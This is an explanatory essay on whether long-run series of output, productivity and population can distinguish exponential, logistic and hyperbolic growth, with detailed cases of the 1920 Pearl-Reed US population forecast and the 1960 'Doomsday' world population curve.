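# Can a single long-run economic series show that technology is accelerating?

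## Which curves are in question, and why short or noisy data cannot separate them

A long-run economic series is a record of one quantity, such as a country's output or population, at regular intervals over decades or centuries. Economists and forecasters use these records to judge how fast technology has advanced and may advance in future. Technology has no natural unit, so they fit a curve to something they can count and infer the pace of progress from the curve. They have often drawn different conclusions from the same data: some that progress is steady, others that it is slowing, and a few that it speeds up further progress and will end in an explosion of growth.

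The usual starting point is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Dividing inflation-adjusted GDP by population gives output per person, the common proxy for living standards. Dividing it by hours worked gives labour productivity, which rises when people use better techniques, but also when they have more machines. To remove the effect of the machines, economists compute total factor productivity (TFP). Its growth is the growth of output minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% in a year and hours by 1%, and capital earns a third of income. Labour productivity then grows by 2%. TFP grows by about 1.3%, which is the 3% growth of output minus 1 point for capital and 0.67 for labour. This remainder includes new technology, but also better management,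 movements of workers between industries, and every error in the other terms.

The same technical history can produce a straight line in one series and an upward curve in another. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, point out that if TFP rises by the same amount every year, labour productivity still curves upward because capital accumulates.

### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

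Wynne and Derr plot US output per person from 1870 to 2024 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Output per person grew by about 1.9% a year on average, through two world wars and the Great Depression. At that rate it doubles every 37 years and rises about 18-fold over the period.

On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, steady growth of this kind looks almost flat in the nineteenth century and steep in the twenty-first, which a newcomer could easily mistake for acceleration. The yearly gain has grown from about 2% of the 1870 level to about 34% of it, but the level has grown in the same proportion, so the percentage growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.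 Acceleration, in the sense that matters for forecasts of transformative technology, is an upward bend on the logarithmic scale.

Wynne and Derr then extend their plot to 2050 in four ways. Output per person keeps growing at its old rate, gets a small lift from artificial intelligence, soars in a "singularity" (machines improve themselves faster and faster until scarcity ends), or falls to zero because the machines have killed everyone. They give the two extreme cases little weight because there is little evidence for them. Still, all four lines start from the same point in 2024, and the data from the previous 154 years fit each of them equally well.

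### The candidate curves

Each candidate curve follows a rule for the growth rate g, which is the change over a year divided by the level y. The levels below start at 1, and t is the number of years elapsed.

| Curve | Growth rate at level y | Level after t years | Shape on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | g constant | e^(gt) | straight line |
| Linear (additive) | g = b/y | 1 + bt | bends steadily downward |
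| Logistic | g = r(1 − y/K) | K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)) | almost straight, then flat at the ceiling K |
| Hyperbolic | g = s·y^B, with B above 0 | (1 − Bst)^(−1/B) | bends upward, vertical at t = 1/(Bs) |
| Exponential with a structural break | g₁ before year T, g₂ after it | e^(g₁T + g₂(t − T)) after year T | two straight pieces with a kink |
| Random walk with drift | g = a fixed mean plus a new shock each year | e^(mean × t + sum of all shocks) | wanders around an average slope |

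Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth belong to one family, in which the yearly gain is proportional to some power of the level. Ord (2026) sets out this family in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* for models of self-improving AI, but the algebra is general. The growth rate is g = s·y^B, where y is the level and s is a constant. Growth is linear when B is −1, exponential when B is 0, and hyperbolic when B is above 0. Much of the argument over whether technology accelerates is about the value of B.

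The value of B makes an enormous difference to the forecast. Under hyperbolic growth, a higher level brings a higher growth rate, which raises the level faster, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The time left until that date is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. If B is 1 and growth is now 2%, the formula reaches infinity in 50 years. If B is 0, growth stays at 2% and the formula never reaches infinity at any finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something stops the process first, but until then the formula may accurately describe a long stretch of history.

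Faster-than-exponential growth does not always imply a date at which the level becomes infinite. In Ord's counterexample, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, so the level grows as a double exponential. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but always stays finite. Evidence that growth rates have risen is therefore weaker than evidence for a hyperbola, and much weaker than evidence for any particular date.

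Logistic growth starts at a proportional rate very close to r, and that rate falls as the level approaches the ceiling K. The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where the level is half of K. Before that point, the curve steepens on an ordinary scale, as an exponential does.

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series at some date. War, a change of policy or a new industry might cause one. Several upward breaks in a row, say from 0.1% growth to 0.5% and then to 2%, look much like a hyperbola when the observations are far apart. Unlike a list of past breaks, though, a hyperbola implies that growth will rise again after the last observation, and roughly when.

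The random walk raises a different problem, because it concerns the effect of shocks rather than the average growth rate. Suppose a recession leaves output 5% below its earlier path. If the series is trend-stationary, meaning that it returns to a fixed trend line, output makes up the loss, and growth might run one percentage point above normal for five years. If the series is a random walk with drift, the loss is permanent and growth returns immediately to its average. Five years of unusually fast growth after a slump may therefore be only a recovery. A random walk can also look as if it bends. With shocks of 2% a year, a typical series will be about 10% above or below its expected path after 25 years, even if its average growth rate never changes.

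### How long before an exponential parts from a straight line

Jones and colleagues give a simple calculation of the wait. Start both curves at 1 with the same initial growth rate g. After t years the exponential stands at e^(gt) and the line at 1 + gt, and as long as gt is small the gap between them is close to (gt)²/2. Now let the measured level scatter around the true one with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of σ. The two forecasts are n standard deviations apart when (gt)²/2 = nσ, which gives

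t ≈ √(2nσ)/g.

For n = 2, σ = 1% and g = 2%, it takes 10 years to tell the exponential from the line. By then the exponential has reached 1.221 and the line 1.200. If the error is proportional to the level, Jones and colleagues put the wait at about 12 years. If growth is 1% a year and the other figures are unchanged, the 10-year wait doubles to 20.

This is a best case, since it assumes that the observer already knows the trend and that the noise in the level is independent from year to year. An observer who has to estimate the starting level and slope from the same data can tilt the straight line to follow the exponential, so the curvature takes about 17 years to reach two standard errors (a standard error is the typical error of an estimate). Permanent shocks make the curves harder to separate than independent noise does, because their effects accumulate. With permanent shocks of 1% and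 a known trend, the two forecasts are two standard deviations apart after 20 to 26 years, depending on whether the shocks keep a constant size or grow with the level. Jones and colleagues estimate permanent shocks of about 3.2% a year when they fit an exponential model to US TFP. With shocks of that size, the wait would be around 70 years.

When Jones and colleagues ran their formal comparison on real data from 1909 to 1949, the period the economist Robert Solow used in his founding study of TFP, the data barely changed the odds they had assumed beforehand. American growth had stepped up around 1930, and a step up in the middle of a short series makes a straight line look more curved.

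The same arithmetic applies to acceleration. A hyperbola differs from an exponential by about B(gt)²/2, as a proportion of the level. Under the easy assumptions, it again takes about 10 years to tell the two curves apart if B is 1, 14 years if B is 0.5, and 31 years if B is 0.1. A weaker tendency to accelerate is harder to detect, but its consequences over a long enough horizon are just as drastic, because even the curve with B at 0.1 reaches infinity at a finite date.

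Observing inventions instead of output could help separate the curves, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* how many inventions that would take. In their model, progress comes in separate improvements. If growth is exponential, the improvements arrive at a constant average rate; if it is hyperbolic, each one raises the rate of arrival by a fixed percentage. An observer who records every arrival and knows both the initial rate and the percentage needs a number of arrivals proportional to the percentage's inverse two-thirds power, so smaller percentages require more arrivals. With the exponent that Li and colleagues use for illustration, 0.39, and a 5% error rate, their formula gives about 29 arrivals if each improvement is 10%, and about 130 if each is 1%. By then the technology would have improved about 15-fold in the first case and nearly fourfold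 in the second. No real observer has such complete information, because, as Li and colleagues say, people see manuscripts, experiments and product releases, and have to guess which of them contain an effective idea.

### Ceilings that leave no trace

Levelling off is harder to foresee than acceleration. Two logistic curves that start at 1 with r at 3%, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000, reach about 4.33 and 4.47 after 50 years. A pure exponential at 3% would reach 4.48. Although the ceilings differ tenfold, the two logistic curves are only about 3% apart after half a century, a gap that one recession could hide. Their growth rates by then, 2.87% and 2.99% a year, are no more help in telling them apart.

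The curves eventually separate, reaching about 17 and 20 after 100 years and about 80 and 288 after 200. But the lower curve passes its inflection in year 153, and a forecaster would have wanted to know about its ceiling well before then.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early observations of a sigmoid (any S-shaped curve, the logistic being the best known) carry much information about the initial growth rate but almost none about the damping that will later slow it. In the paper's most telling example, damping starts only at half the ceiling. Growth below that point is exactly exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken there could not determine the ceiling.

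The logistic formula has only three parameters, so three perfect measurements determine the whole curve, including its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues object that this certainty is false, because the forecaster has assumed the shape of the damping and the ceiling follows from that assumption. Even where the logistic formula is right, noise makes the ceiling hard to estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop in the early-to-middle part of the curve. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), a study of epidemic curves, notes that parameters can stay uncertain even when the fitted curve follows the observations closely.

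Sandberg and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they took five points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added noise, and estimated the ceiling. They repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Both averages are close to 1, but some of that accuracy must come from their assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, since the middle of that range is the true value.

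Fits to early data tend to err in the same direction, usually placing the inflection close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasts of "peak oil" are the standard example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising, and later forecasters kept announcing that the peak was near. Sandberg and colleagues recommend outside knowledge as the main remedy. The size of the population, for example, at least limits how high the ceiling of an epidemic can be, but nobody has a comparable limit for output per person.

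### How long before a change in average growth shows

Often the dispute is only over whether average growth has recently risen. Suppose that annual growth varies around a known mean with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the mean then rises by 1 point. The average of T years of new data has a standard error of 2/√T points, so the rise equals two standard errors when 4/√T = 1, which takes 16 years. Even then, the measured rise has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the wait is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 31 years.

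The figure of 2 points is optimistic. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) reports a standard deviation of 2.4 points for annual growth in US output per person from 1947 to 2014. At that level, the two waits grow to 23 and 45 years. From 1901 to 1946, a period with a depression and two world wars, the standard deviation was 7.8 points. With that much variation, a one-point rise would take more than 240 years to reach two standard errors.

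The wait varies with the inverse square of the change, so large changes show up fast. A jump from 2% growth to 10% is four standard deviations in a single year, and a jump to 30% is fourteen. Either would be plain within a year or two. Most forecasts of AI's economic effect are far smaller. Wynne and Derr cite economists at Goldman Sachs, who expect AI to add between 0.3 and 3 points to annual productivity growth for a decade, with a median of 1.5. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a lower estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu, a total gain of 1.25% over ten years, or about 0.12 points a year. With a standard deviation of 2 points in yearly growth and a known old mean, the waits are as follows.

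| Rise in mean growth | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | about 1,100 | about 2,200 |
| 0.3 points | about 180 | about 350 |
| 1 point | 16 | 31 |
| 1.5 points | 7 | 14 |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 8 points | under 1 | under 1 |

The boosts of 0.12 and 0.3 points would end long before anyone could detect them this way. The median boost of 1.5 points would have about a two-in-three chance of being detected within its own decade. At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a scenario in which world growth rises evenly from 2.07% to 18% a year over two decades. The excess over the old trend would reach two standard errors in about four years.

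Two of the assumptions behind these figures are too strong. One is that the old mean is known, when an economist has to estimate it from a limited number of years of earlier data. With 50 years of earlier data, the 16 years become about 24 and the 31 years become about 84. With only 30, no amount of new data gives an 80% chance, because the uncertainty about the old mean is already too large.

The other assumption is that growth rates are independent from year to year. They may instead be positively autocorrelated, so that a good year makes another good year more likely. Each new observation then adds less information than it would if growth rates were independent. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.3 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the waits of 16 and 31 years become 30 and 58. A correlation of −0.3, which would arise if good years tended to follow bad ones and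 offset them, cuts the waits to about 9 and 17 years. For post-war US output per person, the correction is small. Productivity appears to have more persistent swings, according to Müller and Watson, so its waits are longer.

Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated thousands of series resembling Canadian output per worker, raised their average growth from 1.4% a year at a chosen date, and applied a test designed to find recent breaks. The test had an even chance of detecting a doubling of growth after about six quarters, and a rise by half, to 2.1%, after about five years. These waits are shorter than those above, mainly because Canadian output per worker had been much steadier since the 1980s, and partly because van Norden gave the test the true date of the break, which no one knows in practice.

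His artificial data also had no revisions. Statistical offices revise their figures for years after publishing them, and van Norden found that revisions to Canadian productivity growth were about as large as the growth rates themselves. Evidence for a break in early 1999 persisted through successive quarterly releases until May 2002, when the statistical office revised GDP and the evidence disappeared. In other periods, revisions produced strong evidence of a break where the original figures had given none.

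Some series can reveal an acceleration sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines AI models' scores on many tests into one scale of capability. Using simulated data, it finds that a doubling in the pace of progress would be detectable after about three months, because new models come out often and a doubling is large relative to the noise. But test scores measure what the models can do, not what the economy gains from them, which shows up in the quarterly national accounts.

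### Fit, forecast and cause

Claims about long series conflate three questions: which curve fits the record, whether the curve will continue, and whether technology produced it. Someone can be right about one and wrong about the others.

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. The R² is 0.9956, meaning that the curve accounts for more than 99.5% of the variation in the level of output. The same study finds that a slightly more complicated hyperbola fits better. The simple hyperbola's formula is 227,906 divided by (1987 − t), in billions of dollars, where t is the calendar year. It implies that world output would double between 1973 and 1980, double again by the middle of 1983, and become infinite in 1987.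 It was useless as a forecast almost as soon as the data ended. The high R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the variation in the level falls in the last century or so, and the fit therefore rests on far fewer observations than two thousand years would suggest.

Sandberg and colleagues contrast forecasting with what they call backcasting, which is fitting a curve to a complete history. A forecaster has to fit the curve without the end of the series, which is where the candidate curves differ.

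Müller and Watson show that long-run growth forecasts have to span a wide range. They use decades of post-war US data and allow for the possibility that average growth itself drifts over time. Their 90% range for average labour productivity growth over the next ten years runs from zero to 3.2% a year. For growth in output per person over the next fifty years, the range is 0.8% to 2.8% a year. Over half a century, the lower rate would multiply output per person by about 1.5 and the higher rate by about 4.

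A better-fitting curve does not show why productivity is rising. Measured productivity can rise because firms lay off their least productive workers in a recession, or because they bring idle machines back into use in the recovery. Using TFP does not solve this problem. When van Norden chose a Canadian series to test, he used output per worker rather than the quarterly TFP estimates because the business cycle dominated those estimates.

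Technology can also improve without moving the series. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists gains in quality, convenience and access to information that conventional measures have trouble capturing, and notes that electricity and computers were slow to appear in the productivity figures. A flat series therefore doesn't prove stagnation. But these points are a poor argument for acceleration, because they could be made about any disappointing series.

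*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range technological forecasting, accepts productivity as perhaps the closest available proxy for progress and cites an estimate that the productivity of research has been halving about every 13 years. If that is right, research effort has had to double about every 13 years to keep the growth rate constant. On a logarithmic scale, this growth follows the same straight line as it would if no extra effort had been needed, but how long it continues depends on how long the supply of researchers, human or otherwise, can keep doubling.

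## Two population forecasts: the levelling-off curve of 1920 and the "Doomsday" curve of 1960

Population is the longest series that forecasters have used as a stand-in for technology. They reason that better techniques let more people live on the same land. Two forecasts based on population became famous. In 1920, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University used American censuses to project that the US population would level off just below 200 million. In 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois used estimates of world population to project that it would become infinite in November 2026.

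Both groups used a curve with three constants, and both curves forecast the population well for decades before they failed. The 1920 group assumed that the growth rate falls as the population grows, while the 1960 group assumed that it rises.

### The logistic curve of 1920

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, worked from the thirteen censuses between 1790 and 1910. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints their reasoning at length. Pearl and Reed supposed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to both its present size and the area's unused capacity to support people. They reasoned that people in a thinly settled country see boundless opportunities, have large families and urge their friends to immigrate, and that these forces weaken as the country fills up. Their assumption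 produces the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published some 80 years earlier and which they found independently.

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the equation in its definitive form:

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 e^(−0.03133x))

Here y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million. The inflection comes when the second term of the denominator equals 1, at x = ln(67.32)/0.03133 = 134.4 years. This is the spring of 1914, when the population on the curve is 98.6 million. The last census in the fit, in 1910, recorded 92 million people. Pearl and Reed thus put the inflection four years after their data ended and the ceiling at 2.1 times the latest count. Sandberg and colleagues found this pattern to be typical of fits to unfinished S-curves.

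Pearl and Reed wrote that fitting a curve to raw data cannot by itself demonstrate the law that produced the data, and they made their forecast conditional on "no cataclysmic alteration of circumstances".

The forecast did well for thirty years. The table compares it with the census counts and a second logistic curve, which Pearl and colleagues fitted in 1940 to all the censuses up to that year. The later counts come from *U.S. Population Data*, a table of censuses to 2000. All figures are in millions.

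| Year | Curve of 1920 | Curve of 1940 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The original curve was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. The population then rose above the curve and passed its supposed ceiling between the 1960 and 1970 censuses, probably around 1967. By 2000 the count was more than 50% above the forecast.

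The second curve forecast worse than the first. Pearl and colleagues could not tell in 1940 whether the latest miss was a minor fluctuation or the start of a new trend. They wrote that they refitted the curve anyway partly to keep an earlier promise, and the low 1940 count reduced the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve matched the sixteen censuses more closely than the old one, with a typical error of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million. But it was 5% too low in 1950, compared with less than 2% for the old curve, and it was again less accurate in 1960. Pearl and colleagues had hoped to report in 1950 on which curve forecast better, but Pearl died five days before their paper came out.

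Births and immigration had both risen. Americans had about 2.4 million babies a year in the mid-1930s and more than 4 million a year from 1954 to 1964, the height of the post-war baby boom. Immigration, which Congress had cut sharply in the 1920s, rose again after a new law in 1965. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) attributes the extra growth to migration, since the United States, unlike the world, is an open system. This explanation leaves out the baby boom, which was well under way before the law changed.

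On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate can only fall, so the curve of 1920 could not fit the rebound in American population growth after the 1930s. Growth had fallen from about 35% a decade in the early nineteenth century to 21% in the 1900s and 7% in the 1930s, but it rose to 18.5% in the 1950s, when the curve predicted 7%. The curve also implies that the yearly gain peaked around 1914, at about 1.5 million people. The actual gain averaged 2.8 million a year in the 1950s and 3.2 million in the 1990s.

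The censuses up to 1910 recorded a country that was filling up, with heavy immigration and shrinking families. Most of the baby boom's parents were not yet born. A curve fitted to the census totals could only extend the past combined effect of births, deaths and immigration. The totals contained no information about how many children families would choose to have in 1955 or how Congress would change immigration law in 1965.

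Pearl and colleagues had already allowed for this kind of failure. By 1940, their forecasts were conditional on there being no serious change in climatic, geological, biological, economic or social circumstances. After such a change, they would fit a new curve. This is honest, but it protects the theory from the evidence, because a failed forecast counts only against the particular curve and never against the logistic law. The 2025 paper credits Pearl and Reed with an even more flexible version, in which a population follows a series of logistic curves and starts each one well before the last levels off. Such a population may never level off, so the ceiling of the current curve doesn't limit later growth.

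### How firmly the censuses fixed the ceiling

The curve of 1920 matches the census to the nearest thousand people in 1790, 1850 and 1910, and those three counts are enough to determine its ceiling. Raising the 1910 count by 1% raises the ceiling by 3%, to about 203 million, while raising the 1850 count by 1% lowers it to about 191 million. Choosing different years changes the ceiling more. A logistic curve through the counts of 1790, 1840 and 1890 levels off at 251 million, and one through those of 1810, 1860 and 1910 levels off at 174 million.

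Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this kind of uncertainty by simulation. They generated artificial S-curves, added errors of various sizes, cut the series off at different points and made about 35,000 fits. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

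Pearl and Reed came close to meeting those conditions. Their data reached 47% of the fitted ceiling, and census errors are far below 10%. Under the rule, the ceiling could have been as high as 237 million, but the population also passed that figure in the mid-1980s. This does not contradict the rule, because Debecker and Modis generated their artificial data from true logistic curves, and the American population turned out not to follow one. The rule is also hard to use in advance, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half the range.

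The mathematician William Feller had challenged the assumption of a logistic shape while Pearl was still alive. In *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940), he argued that other S-shaped curves fit the same growth data as well as the logistic does, so a good fit is no evidence for a logistic law.

The ceiling forecast for the American population depends heavily on the choice of curve. The cumulative normal curve, the S-shape that comes from adding up the bell curve, levels off at about 940 million when passed through the same three counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. A Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-shape with a longer upper half, levels off at about 10.9 billion, more than the present population of the world. Both stay within 5% of all thirteen censuses. The logistic fits more closely, with a typical error of about 0.5 million people against about 1 million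 for the normal curve. It also forecast far better up to 1940, when the normal curve was already 21% too high. So Pearl and Reed had some reason to prefer it. But that preference, based on a difference of half a million people in typical error, changed the ceiling by a factor of five or more, far more than the 20% in the rule of thumb.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, reached a similar conclusion about epidemics. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many forecasters were fitting curves to case counts to predict the peak. Castro and colleagues argue that no one can calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrives, or the end of the epidemic even after the turning point. Predictions are reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths spread apart extremely fast. That period is presumably much longer for a population, which takes decades to double,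 than for an epidemic, which can double in days. Pearl and Reed's population forecast held for about thirty years.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* notes that populations often follow the logistic curve closely even when they violate its assumptions, as the American population did up to 1920, and that this has wrongly led people to treat the curve as a universal law. Pearl also applied it to the whole world. According to Time's *Flattened Population*, he expected the world's population to grow from 2.1 billion to 2.6 billion over some 160 years and then stop growing. In April 1959, the geologist V. E. McKelvey put it at more than 2.7 billion, growing by 1.7% a year, in *Resources, Population Growth, and Level of Living* (McKelvey, 1959).

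### The hyperbola of 1960

A logistic curve was never likely to fit the world as a whole. The British statistician Udny Yule pointed out in 1925, in a passage that Shulman reprints, that a population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising cannot be following a simple logistic curve. World population was growing faster in the 1950s than in any earlier century for which there were estimates.

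In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that a human population's growth rate may rise with its size, because people can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger population may therefore be better at overcoming the hazards of its environment. They accepted the logistic curve for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, where each additional individual is one more competitor. For people, they wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants estimated from the data.

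They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, after discarding any that seemed merely to copy another. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here t is the calendar year. The formula typically differs from the population estimates by about 7%. At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the predicted population is infinite. That date corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Naming an exact day was showmanship, since the margin of error was 5.5 years in either direction.

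The finite date follows from the assumption about the growth rate in a few steps. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the population, so the assumption says that

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Now follow the quantity u = N^(−1/k), which for k close to 1 is nearly the reciprocal of the population. It shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change is

du/dt = −(1/k) N^(−1/k − 1) × dN/dt = −a₀/k.

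The powers of N cancel and leave a constant. So u falls by the same amount every year, and a quantity that does so reaches zero at a definite date. Call that date t₀. Then u = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t), and turning u back into N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

When u is zero, N is infinite. In exponential growth, the growth rate does not depend on N, and the quantity corresponding to u is the logarithm of N. This logarithm rises by a constant amount each year, so N remains finite at every date.

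Doubling times give the same result more intuitively. On this curve the population always doubles in about half the time left before t₀. From 1960, with 67 years to go, the first doubling takes about 34 years, the next 17, the next 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula, 1 − 2^(−1/k), gives 0.503.)

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the last observation. They calculated that Charlemagne, with their formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own margin was about 10 years. But the 4% is the time left until the predicted date as a share of the years since the year 0, which has no bearing on the difficulty of the forecast. Over that time, the formula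 has the population rising from under 3 billion to infinity. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The researchers conceded that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

Their date also depended on choosing a hyperbola, as Pearl and Reed's ceiling depended on choosing a logistic. *Footprints to singularity* (2021) fits world population with a curve whose growth rate itself rises exponentially. This curve matches all the figures from 1700 to 1987 within 10% and never becomes infinite. For 1960 it gives 3.0 billion people, and the hyperbola gives 2.8 billion. For their date, 13 November 2026, it gives about 14 billion. The newer curve had the advantage of being fitted to decades of later data, but the two curves were close together in 1960, and nobody could have used an estimate from the reign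 of Augustus to choose between them. Hyperbolic fits to world output have the same problem.

### Objections, and what happened by 13 November 2026

In March 1961, *Science* printed an exchange, Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), *Doomsday*, with letters from several critics and a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. According to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and absurd, but its three authors defended it vigorously and stood by their mathematics. Some readers took the article as a joke about the population scare of the day, while others used it seriously. A chemical industry witness cited the predicted population explosion to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue that pesticides were needed, and the equation appeared in an abortion case before the US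 Supreme Court in 1971.

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that one of the critics' objections was that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. Rough figures show that this objection was strong. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which makes 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 10% in 2017. Around 1960 the world had roughly 35 births a year per thousand people, so the population would have grown by 3.5% a year if nobody had died. The formula's rate is above that from 1998 onward. From late 2022 it is above 25% a year, about the rate if every woman of child-bearing age had a baby every year and nobody died. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the curve was certain to fail before its date, but not when it would fail, or whether the population would be 5 billion or 15 billion by then.

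Von Foerster and colleagues had already answered in the article the objection that most people expected, that food would run out. The population had kept close to the curve over two thousand years and several technological revolutions, so they concluded, correctly, that technology had always managed to feed people and would do so for at least three more generations.

The next table compares their formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

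| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 8% below |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 12% below |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 6% below |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 12% above |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times actual |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was above the "Doomsday" curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the calculation was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. He says the population departed from the curve in about 1993. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the curve in 1994. With the constants as printed, the curve crosses the actual population around 1995.

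The crossing is a misleading guide to when growth slowed. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. Between 1975 and 1990 it grew by 1.8% a year against the formula's 2.2%, and in the 1990s by 1.5% against 3.1%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth had peaked in the early 1960s, a few years after the Doomsday article appeared. By the mid-1970s it was below the formula's rate, but the population stayed above the formula's curve for another twenty years because its earlier growth had put it ahead. So the formula's population figure was most accurate around 1995, when its growth rate had been too high for two decades. Anyone who checks a forecast of acceleration against the level of a series can miss a slowdown in the same way.

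The formula gave a population of about 205 billion for 1 January 2026. The actual population was about 8.3 billion when 13 November passed. UA.News, like some other outlets, described the failed model as exponential, but an exponential model would not have produced a doomsday date. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the latest United Nations projections show the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining.

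### Births and deaths within the total

Von Foerster and colleagues had attributed the acceleration to cooperation. Origo gives the usual explanation that medicine, hygiene and a better food supply allowed more children to survive, while families were not choosing to have more. As survival improved, and as contraception and city life spread, parents had fewer children. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level.

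Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to a little over two children. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families. In most countries birth rates fell without anything so drastic, although China did impose strict limits. In their defence, the article's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had in the previous two millennia, which it did not. But the forecast's value depended on whether that growth would continue, and the 24 estimates could not show this. Nearly all of them came from a time when death rates were high or had only begun to fall, and none from a time when birth rates were falling across most of the world.

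A population total is also a poor place to look for such a change, because its growth is the birth rate minus the death rate. Growth of 1.7% a year can mean 35 births and 18 deaths per thousand people, or 25 births and 8 deaths. Falling mortality can still raise growth a good deal in the first case, but hardly at all in the second. *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) applies the same reasoning to the logistic curve. Early twentieth-century studies had tested the curve on whole populations and found it inadequate, so the paper goes back to the births and deaths that make up the total.

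In 1960, there were signs of the slowdown in figures for separate countries and regions. McKelvey reported that populations were growing by only about 0.6% a year in northern Europe, 2.4% in Canada and Australia, and more than 3% in Mexico and some other poor countries. Some of McKelvey's contemporaries already argued that population growth flattens as people become literate and industrialised, and expected this to happen worldwide. Their evidence was the differences between countries, which a world total does not show. McKelvey was not persuaded by them or by those who expected famine, and thought long-range population forecasts impractical because people had shown that they could control both their numbers and their resources.

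## World output since 10,000 BCE: one accelerating curve or a series of steps

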